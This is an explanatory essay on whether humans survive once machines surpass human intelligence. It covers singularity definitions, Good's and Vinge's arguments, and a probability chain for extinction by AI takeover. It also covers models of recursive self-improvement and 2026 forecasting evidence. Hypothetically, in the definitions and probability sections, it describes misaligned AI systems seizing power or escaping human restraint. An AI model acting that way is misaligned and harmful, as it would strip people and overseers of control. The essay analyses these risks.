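# Human survival after machines become more intelligent than people: the scenarios and the arguments

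## What it means for humans to stop being the most intelligent actors

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence passes the human level and change becomes too fast for people to foresee or steer. Humans now control what happens on Earth, and the usual explanation is that they are more intelligent than every other species. Machines more intelligent than people could end that control. Writers who take this possibility seriously disagree about what would follow. Some expect people to die out, some expect them to survive while machines make the major decisions, and some expect them to stay in control of the machines they build.

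The computing pioneer Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early arguments). People could lose control without dying, and most of the dispute about survival is over how likely they would be to die if that happened.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

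*The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, traces the word "singularity" to a conversation with John von Neumann that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958. Von Neumann had spoken of ever faster technical progress, which seemed to approach a singularity beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essential ingredient.

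By the 2000s people were using the word "singularity" for at least three different theses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, distinguished them in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and stated a modest core claim and a stronger claim for each.

*Accelerating change* is the thesis that technology helps produce more technology, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to how much lies ahead. In its strong form, the thesis holds that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves that forecasters can use to predict when AI will arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is its best-known advocate.

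The *event horizon* is a limit on prediction. Human brains have produced all progress so far, and better minds would produce a fundamentally different kind of future. In Vinge's strong form of the argument, a person would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, just as they would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know its next move.

An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI research, which produces better AI systems, with each round faster than the last. In the strong form, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, until the process reaches physical limits.

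The core claims support one another, as the MIRI essay points out, but their strong forms conflict. A forecaster who extends today's curve for computer chips to 2099 assumes that prediction remains possible once machines surpass human intelligence, which contradicts the strong event horizon claim. The forecaster also assumes that progress keeps its old pace after machines take over research, which contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim.

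The event horizon matters most for the question of survival, because its strong form would rule out any estimate, hopeful or grim. That form seems too strong, since a beginner who can't predict a grandmaster's next move can still bet safely on who will win. Similarly, people who know something about a machine's goals and abilities can predict some things about the outcome without knowing what methods it will use.

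People still mix these senses in public discussion. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared that the world was "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started, using an image of a limit on sight to make a claim about self-improvement. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman quotes Altman and rejects the claim in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). He wrote after OpenAI had released hundreds of machine-written mathematical manuscripts, and he grants that many of the results are correct. But he objects that present systems get better at goals that people supply, and that nobody has explained how such a process would invent new conceptual frameworks, let alone at a rising pace.

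### Good's argument and his change of mind

Irving John Good, a British statistician who had broken codes alongside Turing in the Second World War, gave the classic statement of the intelligence explosion. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an explosion would follow that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

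In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat observes that authors who quote the passage often drop the proviso. The proviso matters because Good expected the machine to tell people how to control it, rather than assuming they would already know. But the machine's advice would be useful only if it were already well disposed toward people, so the proviso identifies the problem of control but doesn't solve it.

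Good also had a reason to think progress would not stop at the human level. B. V. Bowden, another computer pioneer, had said there was no point in building a machine as clever as a man when it was easier to make human brains the usual way. Good replied, in a passage that Barrat reproduces, that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about twice the cost.

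Good gave three answers in forty years to the question of human survival. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that an intelligence explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that it was important to give them the aim of serving people. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opened with the flat statement that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In 1998, in a biographical note that his assistant later gave to Barrat, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

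The mechanism is the same in all three, but Good had changed his mind about whether people could steer it. He wrote his 1965 sentence during the Cold War, and on Barrat's reading he believed that nuclear arms, war and pollution had become problems that people could not solve unaided. If that is right, a world without superintelligent machines has extinction risks of its own, some of which the machines might remove. Whether building them makes extinction more likely overall therefore depends on those risks as well as on the chance that the machines kill everyone.

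### Vinge and the end of the human era

In an essay presented at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Good had thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI proper, large computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He said that if these efforts failed, hardware would level off and the world would have very powerful computers that nobody could turn into a mind.

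Vernor Vinge thought I. J. Good had left out a disturbing consequence of his argument, which is that the machine Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He also did not believe that laws could prevent such a machine, because each advance brings so great a military and economic advantage that a ban only ensures someone else gets there first.

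Vinge's "end of the human era" does not necessarily mean human extinction, which he called "one possibility" and perhaps not the scariest. He asked readers to think of the different ways people treat animals, and imagined human-level minds working as parts of larger machines. He hoped that humans would become their own successors and that those who stayed unaltered would be treated benignly. He gave no probabilities for these outcomes. He insisted that people, as the initiators, can still choose the starting conditions, though he admitted that it may be unclear which choice is right.

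### The actors and the outcomes

*Strong AI* is a machine that can do practically all the intellectual work that people do. Many authors now call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Philosophers also use "strong AI" for the thesis that a suitable program would really have a mind. Human survival does not depend on that thesis, because a system can do catastrophic harm without being conscious or hostile, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*

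*Superintelligence* is a machine, or a group of machines, that outperforms the best humans in practically every intellectual task. Definitions differ in how capable it must be. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) reports definitions ranging from surpassing the brightest individuals to surpassing the combined intelligence of humanity. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe an intelligence explosion as producing systems far more capable than biological humanity as a whole. These thresholds are far apart, since a machine that outperforms every individual expert still faces eight billion people with states, laboratories and armies. Thinking faster is also different from thinking better. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman", and doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would arrive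 at any human insight.

*Misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues aims its developers did not intend. In a *takeover*, misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power, without humans having traded or granted it. In *gradual disempowerment*, people lose influence step by step, without anyone seizing power, as machines replace them in the economy, the state and culture.

*Dominance* here means having the final say over what happens on Earth, as humans collectively have now. Amadori and colleagues use the word for the supremacy that the first state or company to build superintelligence might gain over its rivals. If that state or company kept its machines obedient, humans would still have dominance in the first sense, although very few of them would share in it.

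At any given date, humans are either dominant, alive but no longer dominant, or extinct, meaning that no living humans remain. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from two other disasters that are often called by the same name. In an irreversible civilizational collapse, humanity permanently loses the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilization, though people may remain alive. In permanent disempowerment, humanity permanently loses both its influence over the long-term course of civilization and any realistic way to regain it, though people may be healthy and prosperous. The three disasters can overlap, but none implies another.

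An argument that humans will go extinct has to show more than that they will lose power. People are scattered across the planet and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so a process that wrecked every government and power grid would not by itself kill everyone. Even a population that can no longer have children is not extinct until its last member dies. A disempowered humanity may number in the billions, and whether it survives depends on what the machines do next.

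Labels in the literature obscure the difference between extinction and disempowerment. Amadori and colleagues, for example, use "extinction doctrine" to mean the expectation of extinction *or* permanent disempowerment, so a reader who sees a probability under a label like this cannot tell how much of it refers to deaths.

### How the definition moves the answer

An estimate of the chance of human extinction needs a time limit, such as "by 2100" or "within a century of the first superintelligence", because every species dies out eventually. But a limit can exclude some of the risk. If machines took power in 2095 and people dwindled to extinction over the following sixty years, an estimate of extinction by 2100 would not count that outcome.

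An estimate also has to settle who counts as human. An upload is a working computer copy of a person's brain; descendants might alter their bodies and minds until they formed a new species. Sienicki and Sienicki count the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* as extinction, and note that anyone who thinks successors could carry on humanity's future must say what continuity consists in and classify the cases afresh. The same world can fall on either side of the line:

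| Situation on the closing date | Only living *Homo sapiens* count | Uploads and altered descendants also count |
|---|---|---|
| Nine in ten people have died; the rest farm and trade | Survival | Survival |
| Billions live well; machines decide the large questions | Survival without dominance | Survival without dominance |
| A few thousand people remain, none able to have children | Survival, for now | Survival, for now |
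| No biological people remain; copies of many run on computers | Extinction | Survival |
| People have altered themselves into another species | Extinction | Survival |
| Only machines with no human past remain | Extinction | Extinction, unless the machines count as descendants |

### A chain of probabilities

The route to extinction that most authors have in mind passes through a takeover, and its probability is a product:

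P(extinction by takeover) = P(overtaking) × P(takeover given overtaking) × P(everyone dies given takeover)

"Overtaking" means that machines surpass people in practically every kind of thinking, and all three events must happen within the chosen time limit. "Given" means that we consider only the worlds in which the earlier steps have happened. Because each factor is conditional, the product holds even when the steps influence one another, as they surely do. For example, machines that overtake people in a month leave less time to prevent a takeover than machines that need thirty years.

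The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. If the chance that machines overtake human intelligence by 2100 is 80%, the chance of a takeover given overtaking is 25%, and the chance that everyone dies given a takeover is 50%, then the chance of extinction by takeover before 2100 is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.10, or 10%. The chance of a takeover is 20%, and in half of those cases people survive but lose their dominance. Two people could therefore agree completely even if one gives a 50% chance of extinction given a takeover and the other gives a 10% chance of extinction by takeover overall.

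The total chance of extinction also includes routes without a takeover. Gradual disempowerment might end in extinction, or people might use AI to build a weapon that kills everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar addition in their own calculation. They multiply the chance of a catastrophe by the chance that it ends in one of their endpoints, then add the chance of reaching an endpoint without a catastrophe. Leaving out that last term would mean assuming it is zero. They also note that control can fail before machines surpass humans in every field, so a takeover by narrower systems would need its own term.

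If there is a 2% chance (an invented figure) that one of these other routes causes extinction without the main chain's takeover happening, total extinction risk from AI rises from 10% to 12%. These routes also limit what any single safeguard can achieve. Halving the chance of a takeover would cut the 10% to 5% but leave the 2% unchanged.

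## How machine intelligence could pass the human level and keep rising

AI companies already use AI systems to write code, run experiments and look for better ways to train the next systems. Better systems speed up the next round. I. J. Good thought this loop would certainly end in an intelligence explosion, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it might not. The difficulty of making new discoveries may grow faster than machines' ability to make them, and work that machines can't do may delay everything else.

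Many writers call this loop *recursive self-improvement*, but they disagree about how strong it has to be to count. Two of the paper's authors work at METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, and their note *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) lists definitions that range from any feedback at all to progress that needs no people. The paper instead focuses on *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even though the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. This definition allows for people still doing part of the research.

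### The loop as an equation

The economist Charles Jones published the standard model in 1995 to describe research in the whole economy. Applied to AI, it tracks the level of software, A, which measures how much a developer gets out of a given amount of compute. When A doubles, a developer needs half as much compute to train an equally capable system. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model, fell by a factor of 700 between its release in 2019 and 2026.

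In the model, software improves at this proportional rate:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

R is research effort and c is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is lower. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as software improves.

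When only people do research, a positive β means that a field needs more and more researchers just to keep its pace. Economists have found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Automated researchers could change it, because better software lets the same chips run more of them. If R grows in proportion to A, the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Progress then speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, with the threshold at r = 1.

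Suppose β is 1, so r equals λ, and the first doubling of A takes 12 months (an invented figure). Each later doubling then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before it. This factor is 0.87 at r = 1.2 and 1.23 at r = 0.7.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 14.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| Fifth doubling | 27.6 months | 12 months | 6.9 months |
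| Tenth doubling | 78 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 30 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |
| Time for infinitely many doublings | No limit | No limit | 7.7 years |

At r = 1.2 the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period. No real process can double infinitely many times, so the equation must eventually stop holding. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to run experiments and wait for the results, and because some discoveries depend on earlier ones. An r above 1 therefore means progress speeds up until some limit stops it, and we can't work out from the model how far away that limit is.

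An r below 1 doesn't keep machines below the human level either, because nothing in the equation caps intelligence there. In the 0.7 column, software still becomes about a thousand times more efficient, though this takes thirty years. In practice, developers would also be adding chips and staff during that time.

However, the equation counts researchers and barely accounts for their intelligence. Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. A rise past the human level requires systems that can do new kinds of work, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in intelligence is equivalent to. If it is equivalent to many, the loop is stronger than the equation implies. But intelligence may have grown much more slowly than software efficiency, which would make the loop weaker.

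### What could break the loop

An automated researcher has to test its ideas, and for AI research this usually means training models on scarce chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If progress needs both thinking and experiments, and the supply of chips is fixed, adding more automated researchers eventually stops helping, however high r is. In a milder case, extra thinking still helps but can't fully make up for missing compute. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of the research input, which would cut the effective r to a third of its value. An r of 1.2 would become 0.4, too low to sustain the loop.

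Compute could also limit how much a discovery helps. Past improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones, so developers might gain less from new algorithms if their compute stopped growing. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected to have more compute every year. If so, researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for different improvements, and the past record would overstate the bottleneck.

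Some research tasks may resist automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, its output per unit of compute on those tasks. Efficiency gains alone eventually do little to speed up research, because the tasks that AI can't do come to take up nearly all the time. For example, if AI did nine tenths of the work instantly, research would be at most ten times faster. Something like this is already happening at the AI company Anthropic, where human review of code has become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

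Software progress can also be limited by the parts that AI doesn't improve. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and that AI cuts the compute for one of them by a factor of a hundred. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so efficiency slightly less than doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates while AI improves the easy part and stalls when the hard part uses most of the compute. They expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

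Klainerman thinks that people will have to supply the fundamental ideas in AI research for the foreseeable future. He accepts that AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train its own underlying language model. But he compares such successes with attempts to create life from ordinary chemistry, where scientists have produced many of the components without getting them to sustain one another. Even if he is right, self-sustaining acceleration could still happen, with people supplying the fundamental ideas and machines doing everything else. It would be limited if those ideas came more slowly than the rest of the work. His case rests on an analogy, and he doesn't measure how much of AI research depends on ideas that machines can't produce.

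Data could be another bottleneck. If most apparent progress in algorithms has come from better training data, as some researchers argue, AI systems would have to produce or find better data as well as write better code.

Physical production is slower than software. Better chips need factories, and data centers need land, power and permission to build. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data center projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Economist figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. But physical production can form its own loop. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, which make AI more capable. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, this loop adds to the software loop, so the two together could pass the threshold even if neither could alone. The loop through factories would take longer, which matters for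 how much warning people would get.

### Estimates of the returns to research

In 2025, the research group Forethought published an influential analysis of the software loop by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. Cunningham and colleagues cite it as evidence that past software progress would not have accelerated by itself. In the equation, this means that β is above zero and ideas get harder to find, so acceleration depends on AI systems adding to the research effort.

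Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research organization Epoch AI, estimated r in two ways. They first used the number of published papers to measure research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates were above the threshold of 1 in all three fields, but the ranges were wide and extended below it.

They then used data from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. If software progress has been steady, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They put the yearly growth rates (in natural logarithms) at 1.1 for software, 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff, and gave compute a weight of 0.67. This gives:

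r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is close enough to 1 that a small error in any input would change the conclusion, and some of the errors are probably larger than that. For instance, OpenAI benefits from research done elsewhere, so counting only its own staff and chips misses some of the effort behind its progress. If effort in universities grew more slowly than effort at OpenAI, the true r is higher. The assumption of steady progress may also be wrong, because models that reason at length before answering may have sped progress up.

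The estimate of r depends much more on how compute is treated than on any of these corrections. If more thinking can replace experiments, r is around 1 and the loop might sustain itself. If the two-thirds estimate applies, the effective r is about 0.3, far below the threshold. Ho and Whitfill propose settling this with experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Until someone runs such experiments at a useful scale, the evidence doesn't justify a confident claim in either direction.

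### Where the loop stands in 2026

The simple model assumes that research effort rises in step with software. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Past data suggest that making software about 2.7 times more efficient adds 6.5 points to the score. If the returns to research are 1, which is their rough estimate, the loop sustains itself only if a 6.5-point gain also multiplies research effort by about 2.7, which is about 15% more research effort per point.

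They then estimate how strong the loop has been so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop had roughly 60% of the strength it needed.

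The fourfold figure is self-reported, and the authors think it is very likely too high. It also measures how much individual people speed up, and research as a whole speeds up less because it depends on compute too. Both points suggest the loop was weaker than 60%. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the current figure could be higher because later gains in capability have probably helped research more than earlier ones did. The METR authors describe the calibration as a loose first draft and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

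Most of the other evidence also comes from the companies themselves:

| Measure | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times higher in the second quarter of 2026 than in 2024 | Anthropic's own data |
| How often Claude made better research decisions than human researchers | 64% in April 2026, against 50% for models released in 2025 | Anthropic's own test |
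| Share of OpenAI's research compute spent on running AI coders | 100 times higher after six months | OpenAI, July 2026 |
| Productivity gain that technical workers report | 1.4 to 2 times | METR survey, workers' own estimates |

The first and third rows measure activity, and a company can write much more code or spend much more on AI without learning more about how to build better systems. The same applies to an OpenAI chart that Willison (2026), a software developer, discusses on his blog. It shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. The rise shows that researchers find the tools worth using, but not how much faster they make discoveries. The result on research decisions is more relevant to the loop, because choosing what to try next is one of the tasks that people expected to resist automation.

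Public benchmarks have a similar gap because, as Anthropic acknowledges, they can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems rerun the code behind published papers and check the results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that AI agents now carry out whole research projects, from generating ideas to writing papers. It is still unclear whether they can make frontier AI research more efficient.

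METR has run an outside test that comes closer to the question, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that participants had sped up the training 33-fold through 82 improvements. METR estimated that each further 1% speedup took people about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, and that most of this time went into ideas that failed. It then let six AI models work on a version that people had already heavily optimized, with a budget of up to $10,000. AI agents have made only small contributions to the contest so far.

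This test is demanding because the easy improvements had already been made. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low branches. If the comparison is right, each new system quickly makes the improvements within its reach and then runs out, and the loop continues only if the next system can make harder ones. METR published its result in July 2026, and OpenAI has since released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, so the range of improvements AI can make may already have changed.

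### Why the speed of the rise matters for survival

Suppose developers need six months to find, understand and fix a dangerous fault in an AI system. If software efficiency doubles once a year, the newest systems will be about 1.4 times as efficient when the fix is ready. If it doubles every month, they will be 64 times as efficient, and the fix may no longer work on them. In the worked example with r = 1.2, efficiency would be doubling every month after about seven years if no bottleneck came first.

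If software efficiency doubles every year, a developer six months ahead of its rivals has software 1.4 times as efficient as theirs, and the rivals could still hope to restrain its systems if something went wrong. If efficiency doubles every month, the developer's software is 64 times as efficient. A single company, a government or the AI system itself could then have abilities that nobody else could match. Cunningham and colleagues list this kind of imbalance among the main effects of an acceleration, along with laws and institutions that can't keep up and less time to build safeguards against misaligned AI.

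People outside the companies might also get little warning. An acceleration could be limited at first to work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, while the rest of the economy changed slowly. Ho and Whitfill add that companies might use their best systems for AI research before selling them. Governments that watched employment or economic growth for signs of danger could then miss the acceleration.

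Rapid AI progress alone doesn't make the outcome fatal. Sienicki and Sienicki compare the growth of AI capabilities with the growth of people's ability to monitor and restrain them. They point out that a widening gap doesn't prove that control has failed, because existing safeguards may be stronger than they need to be. A gap that stays the same, however, may already be too wide. AI systems might also help people build better safeguards, although people would have to trust the systems that did the work.

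A slow rise gives people more chances to notice and correct mistakes, and makes it more likely that several developers stay close to one another in capability. But people can waste the extra time, and gradual disempowerment could happen without any sudden rise in what machines can do.

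## When machines might overtake humans

Forecasts of when machines will surpass people mostly extend trends in what AI systems can already do. They rely heavily on two measures, the length of the tasks that the systems can complete and a combined score on many tests. Both have risen faster since 2024. Neither directly measures how close machines are to outperforming people in every kind of thinking, so forecasters who accept the same figures can still predict dates decades apart.

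### How long a task AI can complete

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper by METR, defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and finds the point where that chance falls to 50%. A four-hour horizon therefore means that the model completes half the time tasks that take people about four hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

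GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. GPT-5 reached about three and a half hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025 up to August. Using a larger task set, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, though a correction in March cut the newest values by up to 20%. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. According to the essay *METR Time Horizons*, the horizon is growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

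These doubling times are more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, since some of those times are estimates for tasks nobody finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would change a horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of 12 hours could really be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours.

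Equal increases in task length don't bring equal increases in difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that AI has little more trouble with half-hour tasks than with two-minute ones. Above half an hour, difficulty climbs steadily. The best models crossed the easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, so the trend overstates progress in those years, but not the growth since then.

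METR can no longer place the newest models on this scale because they complete too many of its tasks. The January set contained only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that some releases may not be measured at all. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful,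 and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index draws on many benchmarks, so harder tests can take over when models master the old ones. GPT-4 scored about 126, GPT-5 150, and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. The index ranks models well, but a ten-point gain has no fixed meaning outside it, and nobody knows what score a model would have when it surpassed people.

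In November 2026 METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The index went from rising about 15 points a year to about 29, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the result ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

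Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further weaknesses that METR named. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The finding depends on unreleased models too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace hasn't changed, apart from one jump.

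OpenAI's figures show a much smaller acceleration. Its internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The doubled pace was therefore found at one company, and the industry as a whole may be accelerating far less.

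### The forecasts side by side

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, revised its dates five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The other dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, the public forecasting site Metaculus, the AI companies, and AI Impacts, a research project that surveys people who publish at leading AI venues.

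| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date | Who answered | Median or target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI | November 2026 | The project's own forecasters | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI can automate all white-collar work | November 2026 | The project's own forecasters | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
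| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI", judged by a fixed set of tests | July 2026 | About 1,800 forecasters | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system", with robotics among the tests | July 2026 | About 1,900 forecasters | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | Experts; superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) | 2050; 2047 |
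| AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | 2042 |
| AI Impacts | Machines can automate every occupation | December 2024 | AI researchers (same survey) | 2098 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | September 2026 | The company | March 2028 (target) |
| Anthropic | AI does tasks that take a person weeks | June 2026 | The company | 2027, if the trend holds |

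None of these events is exactly superintelligence. Automating all white-collar work comes closest, while an automated AI researcher might arrive well before machines outperform people in other fields. A company's target also expresses an ambition and is partly addressed to investors.

The Forecasting Research Institute's medians are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the typical expert considers about 80% likely. Without that condition, the median would be later than 2050, because the conditional chance must reach 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8) for the overall chance to reach 50%.

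Some people expect a crisis sooner than anything in the table. In November, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that a disaster would kill very large numbers of people within six months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls such views outliers and reports that most people in AI safety still expect extreme risks to be a few years away.

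### Every task or every occupation

In the two AI Impacts answers, the date for occupations is 56 years later than the date for tasks. But an occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people in 2042, the date for occupations should be no later than 2042.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the gap exists because full automation of labour also requires businesses to adopt the technology. The same gap appeared in the 2023 survey, where the medians were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. But the researchers in that survey were estimating when occupations would become fully automatable, which depends on what machines could do, not on whether businesses adopt them. A more likely explanation is that the two wordings bring different things to mind. "Task" suggests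 something like writing a program, while "occupation" suggests the whole job of a surgeon or plumber, with years of practice and responsibility for the result.

Sarma and colleagues add that framing the same definition differently can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. A survey median is therefore a poor guide to the exact year. The answers also date from December 2024, before most of the progress described above.

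### Why forecasters disagree

Much of the disagreement is over whether research speed-ups compound. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. If the overall pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would bring it to about 1.7 times (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model that matched this figure and got a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. A simpler extrapolation, which assumes that progress continues at its present pace, gave July or September 2027, and their other simple methods gave dates up to mid-2028. Compounding therefore shifts the date of this milestone by months, but it could shift the date of superintelligence by decades, because superintelligence is much further along the simple trends.

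Forecasters also disagree about how reliable a system must be. If a project has ten steps and any failure ruins it, a system that succeeds at each step half the time completes the project about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% it succeeds about 11% of the time, and at 99% about 90%. Retrying improves these odds when failures are easy to spot. Three attempts with a 50% success rate give an 88% chance of at least one success. This is often possible in software but not in surgery. A 99% horizon would be more informative for dangerous work, but measuring one would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, almost all of them free of errors.

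It is also unclear which time horizon would mark the end of human programming. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted that any finite horizon would, and began using the measured speed-up of engineers and the companies' revenue instead.

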